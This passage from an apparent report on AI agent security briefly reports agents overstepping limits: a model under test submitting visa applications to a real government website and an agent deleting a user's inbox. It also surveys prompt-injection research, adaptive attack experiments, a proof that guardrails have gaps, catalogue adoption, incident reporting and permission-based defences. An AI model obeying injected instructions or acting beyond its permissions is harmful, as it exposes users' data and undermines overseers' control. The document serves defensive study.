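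The agents often followed injections that they could recognise as attacks. Chen and colleagues separately asked 15 models whether a page contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked. A better description of the attack might not have helped much in those cases.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, including many of the leading ones. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep the agent's reply from revealing it. Every model failed at least once, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call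 these rates an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because the competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But the limit applies only to the attacks people tried, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

The organisers shared attacks with the models' developers and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August. By autumn 2026, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Developers can evidently learn to stop attacks they have seen.

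Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that figure in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They then looked for attacks that the developers had not seen. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent has two unrelated sets of tools and needs only one set for the user's task. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent use a particular tool from the other set, with almost exactly the right inputs. The action is usually harmless, because the team wanted to test whether a model sticks to its user's instructions, separately from whether it knows that an action is dangerous.

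The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. They shared notes and their best results, and could make 320 attempts on each scenario. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
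| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score against the weaker attacker, but a stronger attacker with more attempts succeeded in a third of the scenarios. A perfect score may therefore only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence, handles this well. Its own adaptive attack made no progress against most combinations of model and defence, but the paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks.

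These percentages don't predict how often attacks succeed against finished products. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters that Google normally runs around Gemini, and a model might refuse a harmful action more readily than a harmless one. In a smaller test with the usual filters on, they attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash using AgentDojo's malicious goals, with GLM-5.3 as the attacker. They succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That test differed from the main one in too many ways to show which change mattered most.

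An outside attacker also can't usually watch a company's agent fail hundreds of times, but anyone can subscribe to a publicly sold product and practise on their own account. Agents that a company builds for its own staff are better protected from this, although CAISI's attacks worked in environments they were not written for.

### Vassilev's proof

Experiments can only show that particular defences failed. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, tries to prove that every fixed defence must have gaps. Vassilev, who also led the work on NIST's taxonomy, adapts a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel showed that a finite set of rules for arithmetic, if it is free of contradictions, can't prove every true statement about arithmetic.

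In Vassilev's paper, a policy determines which prompts a system must refuse. A "checker" represents the guardrails that enforce it, such as filters and classifiers. The checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The theorem says that for every checker there is a true statement T, related to the forbidden prompts, such that:

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

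In other words, T is true but the checker will never accept a proof of it.

The argument uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, whereas a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. The proof then runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text.
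2. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program prints that x and stops.
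4. This search program is short. The number n appears in it once and takes up about log₂ n bits, and the rest has a fixed length. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and n is one million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. Suppose the search succeeds. A program of 10,020 bits has then printed a prompt that, according to an accepted proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds and the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

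Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length, and points out that there are still far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but the proof doesn't quite establish this. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving that statement. For example, a filter that rejects every prompt containing the word "bomb" correctly blocks infinitely many prompts without using any information about the programs that could print them. A filter that rejects everything is completely secure, though useless. Applying the theorem to real guardrails also requires assuming that no workable rule matches harmful intent exactly. Vassilev's separate argument for this assumption, that language is ambiguous and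 people can disguise a request in endless ways, is very plausible but isn't part of the proof.

Two papers from November 2026 prove limits closer to what a blocklist does. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that no finite blocklist can stop every program that behaves like a given dangerous one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no finite rulebook with machine-checkable evidence can approve all safe programs and no unsafe ones.

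None of these theorems gives a failure rate. A guardrail is imperfect by their standard whether it fails every day or has a single gap that would take a century to find. Vassilev also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works.

Lists of known attacks are still useful despite the theorems. A rule against a known prompt stops that prompt, and Vassilev recommends adding such rules as people discover new attacks. The practical difficulty is deciding how broad to make them. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to detect injections, it had the best overall score of the general-purpose models but also flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages, and few people would keep using a browser agent that refused that many.

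### What faster updating can achieve

In June 2026, NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* drew on the proof to recommend that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers keep updating their guardrails against them, and organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. In it, Vassilev says the goal is to make finding new exploits cost more than attackers can afford.

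The experiments support this advice at least as well as the proof does. Gemini's developers had largely stopped the attacks from the public competition, but a new search found attacks that succeeded in a third of the scenarios against the strongest Gemini model tested.

Updating a catalogue faster doesn't overcome the theoretical limit, because every version of the list is still finite. It can make attacks less profitable, though. Roughly, developing a new attack is worthwhile if:

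daily gain × days until defenders block it > cost of developing it

Suppose an attack costs $40,000 to develop and earns $500 a day until companies have deployed a defence against it. If that takes 300 days, the attacker earns $150,000 and makes a profit of $110,000, but if it takes 30 days, the attacker earns $15,000 and loses $25,000. These figures are invented, but they show how deploying defences sooner could discourage an attacker even if no guardrail is perfect.

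The cost of developing an attack can also fall. If AI tools reduced it to $10,000 in this example, the attack would be profitable again even with a 30-day delay. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, newer Gemini models resisted the same attacker in many more scenarios than older ones did, which makes attacks more expensive. But a more capable attacker did better against every model. Whether updating keeps up depends on whether models or attackers improve faster, and one set of tests can't settle that.

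Faster updating helps least against an attacker who writes an attack for one target and keeps it secret.

### How often attackers reuse known methods

The strongest argument for catalogues of known attacks is that most attackers probably copy public methods rather than invent new ones. If so, blocking those methods prevents real harm, even though a determined expert could find another way in.

Kurakin and colleagues' work gives this some support. They gave some of their AI attackers a collection of strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself, the collection raised the share of scenarios the attacker broke within 150 attempts from 9% to 27%. When the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon attacked, the share barely changed, from 65% to 66%. Blocking known methods would therefore probably stop mainly weaker attackers, though the experiment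 didn't test such a defence.

Keeping the collection of strategies up to date helped the attackers as well. When Gemini 4 Argon started with no strategies but could save each new one that worked for later scenarios, it broke 95% of the scenarios.

The same attack can also work on more than one product. In the public competition, some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attack on a leading model is therefore worth recording even after the model's developer has fixed the flaw, because companies using weaker models may still be vulnerable to it.

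There is no good figure for the share of real incidents that used a technique already in a catalogue. The incident registry in the previous section can't provide one, because the fact that an incident fits one of OWASP's broad categories doesn't show that the attacker reused a known method, or that a defence based on that category would have worked. To find out, investigators would have to record whether the method was public before the attack and whether the victim had the recommended defence in place.

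Dates provide some indirect evidence that attackers learn methods from published descriptions. Tool poisoning, malicious skills and memory poisoning were all public for months before their first reported use outside research. VulnCheck's figures imply that about 71% of the flaws it newly recorded as exploited in 2025 had a CVE record before the first known attack. Neither comparison proves that attackers learned the method that way.

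The injections that Chen and colleagues collected come closest to a direct measurement. The team extended an older list of attack types to fit what they found on real websites. The three types they added account for at most a tenth of the injections from those sites, so most of the others probably fitted types already on the list. However, the sample favours known methods, because the team found the pages with a detector and text patterns, either of which could miss an unfamiliar attack.

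At most 4% of the original injections worked on any of the seven models. The people who planted them had apparently not adapted them to these agents, so the attacks in this sample were much more like a static test than an adaptive one. Attackers may start adapting their injections, since the system that rewrote these so successfully used only commercial and openly available AI models.

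## What practitioners adopt

Catalogued defences probably stop attackers who copy known methods, but only if organisations put those defences in place. Most of the public evidence shows companies citing the catalogues or matching their products with the entries. Much less of it shows companies changing a design because of an entry, and independent audits of agents are only beginning.

### Four levels of adoption

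| Level | What the organisation does | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Citing | Mentions the catalogue in a document | That the reference exists |
| Mapping | Matches its product's features or its tests with entries | Whether each match makes sense |
| Changing a design | Builds or alters something because of an entry | What changed, if the organisation publishes it |
| Being audited | Lets someone else check it against the catalogue | Who checked, and which systems |

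An organisation need not go through these levels in order. It could pass an audit without changing anything because it already had the right controls. An engineer could fix a weakness after reading an entry and never mention the catalogue. Companies advertise citations and mappings but seldom explain their design decisions, so the public record overrepresents the first two levels.

### Downloads, citations and mappings

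OWASP counted more than 10,000 downloads of its 2026 LLM list in the first 48 hours. The downloads are good evidence of interest but not of what people did next, so they don't reach even the first level of adoption.

In announcing a new list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who lead OWASP's work on agents, name several large users of its agent guidance. They write that Microsoft's work on how agents fail refers to OWASP's threat taxonomy, and that products from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft "reference or embed" it. This is OWASP's own account, and "reference or embed" could describe anything from a footnote to a working feature.

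Citations can also be careless. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) reduces the agentic list's ten entries to five classes and labels two of those classes with numbers from the LLM list.

Microsoft's own publications confirm that it has reached the second level. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced open-source software that checks an agent's actions before they run. Microsoft matched a feature with each of OWASP's ten agentic risks, such as signed plugins for supply chain attacks, and the toolkit can collect compliance evidence for all ten. Microsoft says this alignment is "by design", but also that it borrowed the architecture from operating systems and did the mapping when OWASP published the list. The list may therefore have affected how Microsoft labeled the features more than how it designed them.

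Some matches are loose. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* does the same exercise for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. One match is convincing because an agent can't add to its own tools unless someone republishes it, so an injected instruction can't quietly give it a new way to send data out. But Microsoft also matches the ability to disable an agent with Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. Disabling an agent limits the damage once someone has noticed a forged message, but it doesn't help anyone recognise the forgery. Microsoft's researchers had reported attempts at Memory and Context Poisoning in February, yet the article names no feature for that risk, although it links to a fuller table.

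The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) endorsed ATLAS more cautiously. In its April Technology Radar, almost five years after MITRE launched ATLAS, it rated the framework "Assess", which means worth exploring and ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt".

### Changes to a design

Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that the web hosting company GoDaddy has built OWASP's proposed naming service for agents and uses it in production. GoDaddy did not necessarily adopt it in response to a listed attack.

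The best-documented example comes from Anthropic and concerns attackers who use AI, not attacks on agents. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It maps 13,873 observations to version 18 of ATT&CK, and these cover all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. Every observation fitted an ATT&CK category, but Anthropic had chosen accounts that it knew enough about to map.

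ATT&CK had no way to describe how the most dangerous actors combined techniques. It had no identifier for an AI agent that runs the stages of an attack and decides in real time what to do next, without human intervention. The number of techniques an actor used correlated only weakly (0.27) with Anthropic's risk score. The actor with the maximum score used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors, so an analyst who only counted techniques would have missed what made this actor unusual. Anthropic designed the score and included the model's contribution to the harm, so the weak correlation depends partly on that choice.

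As a result of the mapping, Anthropic expanded its detection systems to catch the techniques associated with high scores. It also began developing signals for the behaviour that ATT&CK lacked, and is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

Teams that want to follow a catalogue's advice may still find it hard to do so. OWASP recommends vetting data and models before use, but *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems reported by developers of AI projects, found that this isn't always easy because developers usually can't see inside a model. A company could include the recommendation in its policy without having a reliable way to carry it out.

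### What the surveys measure

The broadest surveys cover AI in general. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 security and IT practitioners whose organisations were using AI or planning to, and from a separate group of 57 senior security leaders. When asked "How would you describe your organization's current approach to AI risk management?", 36% of practitioners and 50% of leaders said they had a formal programme.

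The gap may not reflect a real difference in perception, although Bromiley treats it as one. Because the sample includes only 57 leaders, the gap's margin of error is about 14 points, as large as the gap itself. The two groups may also work for different organisations.

Fifty-four percent of the practitioners said there were no established frameworks for AI audits, compared with 52% in 2025, so OWASP's agentic list seems to have made little difference. That makes some sense, because a list of attacks doesn't specify what evidence an auditor should collect.

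The survey also found that 69% of organisations carry out AI-specific assessments of outside suppliers, while 47% trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit. Bromiley concludes that many of these assessments must be form-filling. Companies may instead examine their most important suppliers and trust the rest. SANS (2026), a security training company, lists 14 sponsors for the survey, including Microsoft, Google and Zenity. SANS and its sponsors could gain business from organisations that feel unprepared.

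ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people. It found that 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, and 25% had no active policy. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 56% of respondents to the same poll were unsure how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. For agents, this matters more than the policy figure, because a company can add "Rogue Agents" to its risk register without knowing how to stop one.

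The surveys that deal with agents specifically come from security vendors, which benefit when the danger looks large and existing protection looks poor:

- **NeuralTrust**, which sells security for AI agents, asked 164 respondents, "At what stage is your organization in adopting AI agents?", according to NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026). NeuralTrust reports that 19% used agents for internal tasks and 4% let them deal with customers autonomously. The second figure represents about seven respondents.
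- **IRONSCALES**, an email security company, surveyed 501 US IT and security professionals in October 2026. Cross reports that most enterprises deploying agents had already had an incident involving one, but gives neither the exact share nor the definition of an incident.
- **Darktrace**, which sells defensive AI, found that 92% of security leaders were concerned about agents and 96% thought defensive AI significantly improved their security, according to Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

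A survey by Check Point, another vendor, is more useful than surveys that ask whether people are worried, because it comes closer to measuring protection. However, it covers AI applications generally, not just agents. TechInformed reports that only 17% of organisations had broadly deployed controls such as output filtering and authorisation for tool use, and that 56% had no formal security testing for generative AI applications or tested them only occasionally. Check Point sells such controls, so it benefits from reporting low deployment.

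None of these figures shows which catalogues organisations use, but an informal poll on Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs* page compares frameworks. NIST's AI risk framework got 50% of the votes, and OWASP's guide and ATLAS got 10% each. All the percentages are multiples of ten, so as few as ten people may have voted.

### Why teams choose short lists, and what it costs to combine them

OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to securing AI systems, runs to 384 pages, whereas the names of the ten risks in an OWASP Top 10 list fit on one slide. A manager can discuss ten risks in a meeting, and a vendor can plausibly claim to address them all, which few vendors could do for the 170 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS. Microsoft also calls the Top 10 lists a common baseline in security programmes, so many teams already know the format.

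People who use OWASP's names for risks don't necessarily accept its ranking. In another poll on the Gartner page, 169 participants chose the risks from OWASP's 2023 list that concerned them most. Insecure output handling got 40%, while prompt injection, which OWASP ranked first, got 13%.

A short list is rarely enough by itself. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which proposes its own assessment method, points out that OWASP's LLM list has no method covering a system's whole life cycle and that ATLAS has no procedure for assessing a system. Chang and colleagues add that organisations have to look outside ATLAS for governance practices. Companies therefore combine several frameworks, which requires working out which entries correspond.

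Mapping OWASP's ten agentic risks to the 170 entries in ATLAS involves 1,700 possible pairs. A specialist could dismiss most of them at a glance, but the rest need judgement because one attack often fits several entries. The specialist also has to revisit the mapping whenever either catalogue changes, and ATLAS now changes monthly.

The work also grows quickly with the number of frameworks. Comparing every pair among n frameworks takes:

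n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons

Matching five frameworks to one another takes ten separate mappings. Linking each to a central list takes only five, but the list is then a sixth framework that someone has to maintain. The newsletter Resilient Cyber attributes "framework sprawl" to the industry's habit of replacing what already exists. In September 2026, OWASP highlighted a shared "crosswalk" linking its guidance with other frameworks. This could save each company from doing the matching alone, if OWASP keeps it up to date.

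### Contracts, audits and insurance

Nobody has to follow OWASP's lists, but a customer can write one into a contract, or an insurer can make cover depend on a certificate that uses it. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, brings these pressures together. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls, which it maps to ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, describes how it works:

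1. A company that sells an agent decides which agent to certify and chooses an auditor that AIUC has accredited.
2. The auditor collects evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does the technical testing.
3. AIUC issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.
4. The certificate allows the company to buy AIUC's insurance for the agent, and customers may ask to see it before they buy.

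Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. This gives them an incentive to be strict, but only for losses that the insurance covers.

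A certificate's scope may be a more immediate problem for customers. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor could certify a simple support agent while a customer uses a version with more tools. Zeltser advises customers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has added the AIUC-1 standard to its public registry. The listing isn't a fully independent endorsement, because the Alliance contributed to the standard, as did MITRE.

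Auditors have good reason to use a fixed version of a catalogue. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, base their method on one ATLAS release so that the same evidence always produces the same rating. They tested it on specific versions of five open-source AI projects. When a project's rating improved, the improvement had to come from a change in the project, not from a new ATLAS release.

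The disadvantage is that a fixed version keeps getting older:

age of the guidance = age of the edition at signing + time since signing

If a customer signed a three-year contract in June 2026 that named OWASP's latest LLM list, the 2025 edition, the list would be 19 months old at signing and 55 months old when the contract ended. A contract that named the November 2025 release of ATLAS would leave out tool poisoning, which MITRE added about two months later.

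A contract can instead require compliance with "the latest version", but the supplier then has to agree to requirements that nobody has written yet. Freezing the version matters less for general controls such as least privilege.

### A shared vocabulary or a substitute for protection?

Thoughtworks has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". Anthropic's experience supports this, since ATT&CK gave its staff a consistent way to compare hundreds of actors.

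*Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) lists four questions that security teams should ask: what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it and whether they did a good enough job. ATLAS mainly helps answer the second. A team could map its agent to every relevant ATLAS entry and still be unable to answer the last two.

The best evidence that mapping can mislead comes from ordinary computer security. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the October 2022 detection rules of three commercial products. The products covered 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. Without the rules rated low or medium risk, coverage fell to 25% or 26%, so about half of the coverage depended on alerts that analysts were less likely to prioritise.

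Virkud and colleagues then compared how vendors classified 37 threats, such as particular malicious programs, that at least two sets of rules mentioned by name. Vendors sometimes assigned the same threat to different techniques, so two products can claim to cover the same technique without detecting the same attacks. Complete coverage was also unrealistic, since 53 of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products, in some cases because there was no effective way to detect them. Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining alerts but a poor measure of how well a product detects attacks, though at least 19 security vendors were using it in their advertising.

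The problem is probably worse for agents, because OWASP's ten categories are much broader than ATT&CK's techniques. A vendor can match almost any sensible feature to at least one OWASP category.

None of the surveys and studies described here compares incident rates between organisations that use a catalogue and those that don't, so they can't show that adoption reduces incidents. A simple comparison could mislead, because companies that map their systems carefully probably monitor them more closely and so discover more incidents. A fairer test would randomly assign similar agents to teams that apply a catalogue's defences and teams that follow their usual practice. Red teams could then try the listed attacks and new variants on both groups of agents.

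## Ways to shorten the delay or depend on it less

Organisations can learn about new attacks from incident reports published before the next catalogue edition. They can also limit what their agents are able to do, which reduces the damage even from attacks that nobody has described yet but makes the agents less useful.

### OWASP's quarterly round-ups

OWASP's generative AI project has published round-ups of recent incidents since early 2025. According to *OWASP Gen AI Incident & Exploit Round-up, Q2’25* (2025), the project collects cases from online sources and direct reports, and includes research findings as well as real attacks. For each case, it aims to describe the impact, how the attack worked, which OWASP risks apply and what defenders can do.

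The round-up for the first quarter of 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April and came out on 14 April. The news site Claw Times lists its eight incidents:

| Incident | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mexican government breach | Attackers used Claude and other AI tools to automate their work, exposing about 150 GB of tax and voter data |
| OpenClaw inbox deletion | An agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox |
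| Meta internal agent | An agent exposed data because of a fault in its privileges or configuration |
| Vertex AI "Double Agent" | Privilege abuse on Google's AI platform |
| Claude Code | A source code leak and a related malware campaign |
| Mercor and LiteLLM | A supply chain attack that affected AI labs |
| Flowise | Attackers exploited CVE-2025-59528 to run code through an MCP setting |
| GrafanaGhost | An indirect prompt injection that could send data out through Grafana's AI features |

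Only GrafanaGhost is clearly a prompt injection. In the Mexican case, the attackers used AI as their own tool, and Claw Times mentions no attacker in the OpenClaw and Meta cases. This mix suits a manager who wants a general picture, but it makes the incident count a poor measure of attacks on agents.

An incident on 1 January would have appeared in this round-up 103 days later, and one on 11 April three days later. If incidents were spread evenly over the period, the average delay would be 53 days. That is much shorter than the eight months tool poisoning took to reach OWASP's ranked list, though MITRE's OpenClaw investigation was even faster. A quarterly round-up could have reported the malicious email tool of September 2025 in early October, two months before OWASP's list came out.

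Round-ups also miss a lot. OWASP doesn't claim they are complete, and they can't include attacks that victims keep private. Claw Times notes that researchers disclosed several serious flaws just after the first-quarter cut-off, including one in an MCP component with a severity score of 9.8. These flaws could not appear until the next edition, for which the OWASP GenAI Security Project selected only six cases.

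### Incident sharing in the United States

NIST would like companies to share reports of AI incidents more systematically, but this work is still at the planning stage. More than 400 people attended its workshop on the subject in May 2026, and when NIST announced the resulting report, IR 8621, it listed incident information sharing as an area for future work, along with an update to its general guide to incident response. It also wants to clarify the responsibilities of model developers, the companies that deploy models, and users. Clearer responsibilities would help after a prompt injection, when the developer may have the model's records while the deploying company has the email containing the injected instructions.

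At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, with guidance for each (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). Prompt injection was their first example of an attack. If reports followed this division, anyone cataloguing attacks could find them without reading through cases like the OpenClaw deletion.

Another presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and helps everyone learn, from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority by a deadline. Catalogues mainly need information sharing, because a formal report may not be passed on by the authority that receives it.

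The US government has recently pushed for more reporting. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and chose an official to design a process for reporting incidents such as breaches and hacks, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published that month include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but they are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They would be of little use to a bank whose customer service agent obeyed a planted email, particularly because they exclude actions directed by an attacker.

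### The EU's 24-hour duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has legal force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
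2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notice with an initial assessment.
3. For a flaw, it sends a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice.

The manufacturer submits each report once, through an online platform, and it goes to a national incident response team, the teams in other EU countries where the product is available, and ENISA. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to Constantin. He also points out that the Act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. If a shop lets its support agent refund any customer any amount, and an attacker exploits this, the product itself may have no flaw to report.

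Hosted agents may also fall outside the duty. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that, under the European Commission's guidance, the Act applies to software that users obtain and run on their own systems, rather than software that runs remotely.

Applying the duty to cases from earlier sections, as if it had already been in force, gives a rough idea of its reach:

| Case | Would the manufacturer have had to report? |
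|---|---|
| Tool poisoning, as Invariant Labs demonstrated it | No, because no attacker was known to be using it |
| EchoLeak | No, because Microsoft fixed it before any known exploitation |
| Langflow, attacked about 20 hours after the advisory | Probably, once the manufacturer knew of the attacks |
| The malicious MCP email tool | The attackers published the tool themselves, so an honest report was unlikely |
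| A bank's own agent, hijacked by an email | Probably not, if the bank built it only for its own staff |

Someone else could still have reported the email tool. According to TechTarget, severe incidents include the introduction of malicious code into a product, so a vendor that had built the tool into its own software would probably have had to report the incident.

The duty should therefore alert the authorities to real exploitation much sooner, but it does little for attack classes that only researchers have demonstrated. It also doesn't create a public catalogue entry, so customers benefit only if the authorities or the manufacturer warn them.

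### Limits that work without naming the attack

Other safeguards don't depend on anyone hearing about the attack first. In a column that Constantin summarises, Steve Wilson of OWASP recommends replacing general connectors with read-only tools, making the agent act within the user's own limited permissions, checking each request before it reaches another system, and asking a person to approve anything hard to reverse.

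Narrow permissions limit what an attacker gains by taking control of the model. If an agent can read only one customer's order, no injection can make it read anyone else's.

Separating untrusted content from actions makes it harder for an attacker to take control of an agent's tools. For example, one model could read an invoice and pass only its number, date and amount to a second model, which can use the payment system. A hidden instruction can't fit into a field that accepts only a date. The attacker can still falsify the amount, though. The method is also much weaker when the second model needs free text, because a hidden instruction may survive in a summary.

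Human approval gives someone a chance to stop an action before it does permanent damage. It works only if the person sees the whole action and the agent can't turn the approval off. But Cursor's approval window hid the stolen key during Invariant Labs' experiment, and a crafted prompt could disable the approval step in Amazon's Strands tools. Asking for approval only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should also help, because people who have to approve every step will probably stop reading the requests.

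### The same email sent to two agents

In the email attack from the first section, an employee asks an agent to summarize messages about a supplier. Suppose the model follows the hidden instruction whether the company has given the agent broad or narrow permissions.

| Step | Broadly permitted agent | Narrowly permitted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the email | The model follows the hidden instruction | The model follows the hidden instruction |
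| Finding files | It searches everything the employee may open | It can read only messages to and from this supplier |
| Sending them out | It can email anyone and open any web address | It has no tool for sending, and the software showing the summary loads no outside images or links |
| Result | The attacker receives the files | The employee receives a strange or misleading summary |

The company didn't have to recognise the email as an attack or find it in a catalogue. The protection would have been the same if the attacker had used a method that researchers first described the following year.

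The narrow agent loses some useful functions, since it can't compare the supplier's prices with a contract stored elsewhere or send a reply. The company could still let the agent draft the reply and have the employee approve the recipient and the text.

The narrow agent can still cause harm through what it tells the employee. The hidden instruction might make it report the attacker's bank account as the supplier's new one, and the employee might then pay the next invoice into that account. The agent would still have acted within its permissions. A rule that staff confirm new bank details by phone would stop this, but that safeguard is not part of the agent's software.

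### No successful attacks, but one blocked payment

In July 2026, Kodathala evaluated a design of this kind called aiAuthZ, a gateway that runs on a separate computer from the agent. Users sign their messages with a secret key, and the gateway checks every tool call against the permissions of whoever sent the latest verified message. It can also limit the details of a call, such as which file the agent opens or whom it emails. Web page text that claims to come from the boss has no valid signature, so it gives the agent no extra authority.

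Kodathala tested 15 models in eight attack scenarios. Without the gateway, the fully evaluated models each refused between 38% and 100% of attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway, no attack succeeded against any of the 15. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, so speed wasn't an obstacle.

A second test used AgentDojo's simulated bank. The agents attempted seven tool calls the attacker wanted, and the gateway blocked all seven. Spotlighting, which marks outside content so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, let two injections succeed. But the gateway also blocked a legitimate first-time payment. This kind of mistake is hard to avoid because a rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts will also block the first payment to a new supplier.

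Seven calls are too few to establish a failure rate. If they were a random sample and the true failure rate were p, the chance of blocking all seven would be:

(1 − p)^7

With p = 0.35, that is about 5%, so a gateway that failed on about a third of such calls could still have had a perfect score by luck. Kodathala also built the system and based the eight scenarios on the same incidents that motivated its design. The result mainly shows that well-chosen rules can stop these attacks whichever model the agent uses. A harder test would let attackers study the rules and look for harmful actions the rules allow.

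Kodathala examined nine incidents from the earlier exercise with live agents and found that the full gateway would have stopped all of them, while a simpler design that checked the details of each call but not who had asked for it would have stopped four. Limiting tools without checking identity may therefore fail to prevent many incidents when several people can send messages to the same agent.

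Kodathala also criticises several defences from 2025 for enforcing their rules in the same trust domain as the agent, where an attacker who controls the model may be able to influence them. A separate gateway can still be bypassed. When Kodathala left an agent's built-in tools switched on, the model used them to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

### Rules that software can enforce

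Companies often put the rules that limit an agent in its prompt or scatter them through its code. Microsoft points out that rules in a prompt share a channel with text an attacker may control, and that rules scattered through code are hard to audit or reuse. A machine-readable standard would let a security team write the rules once and apply them to many agents.

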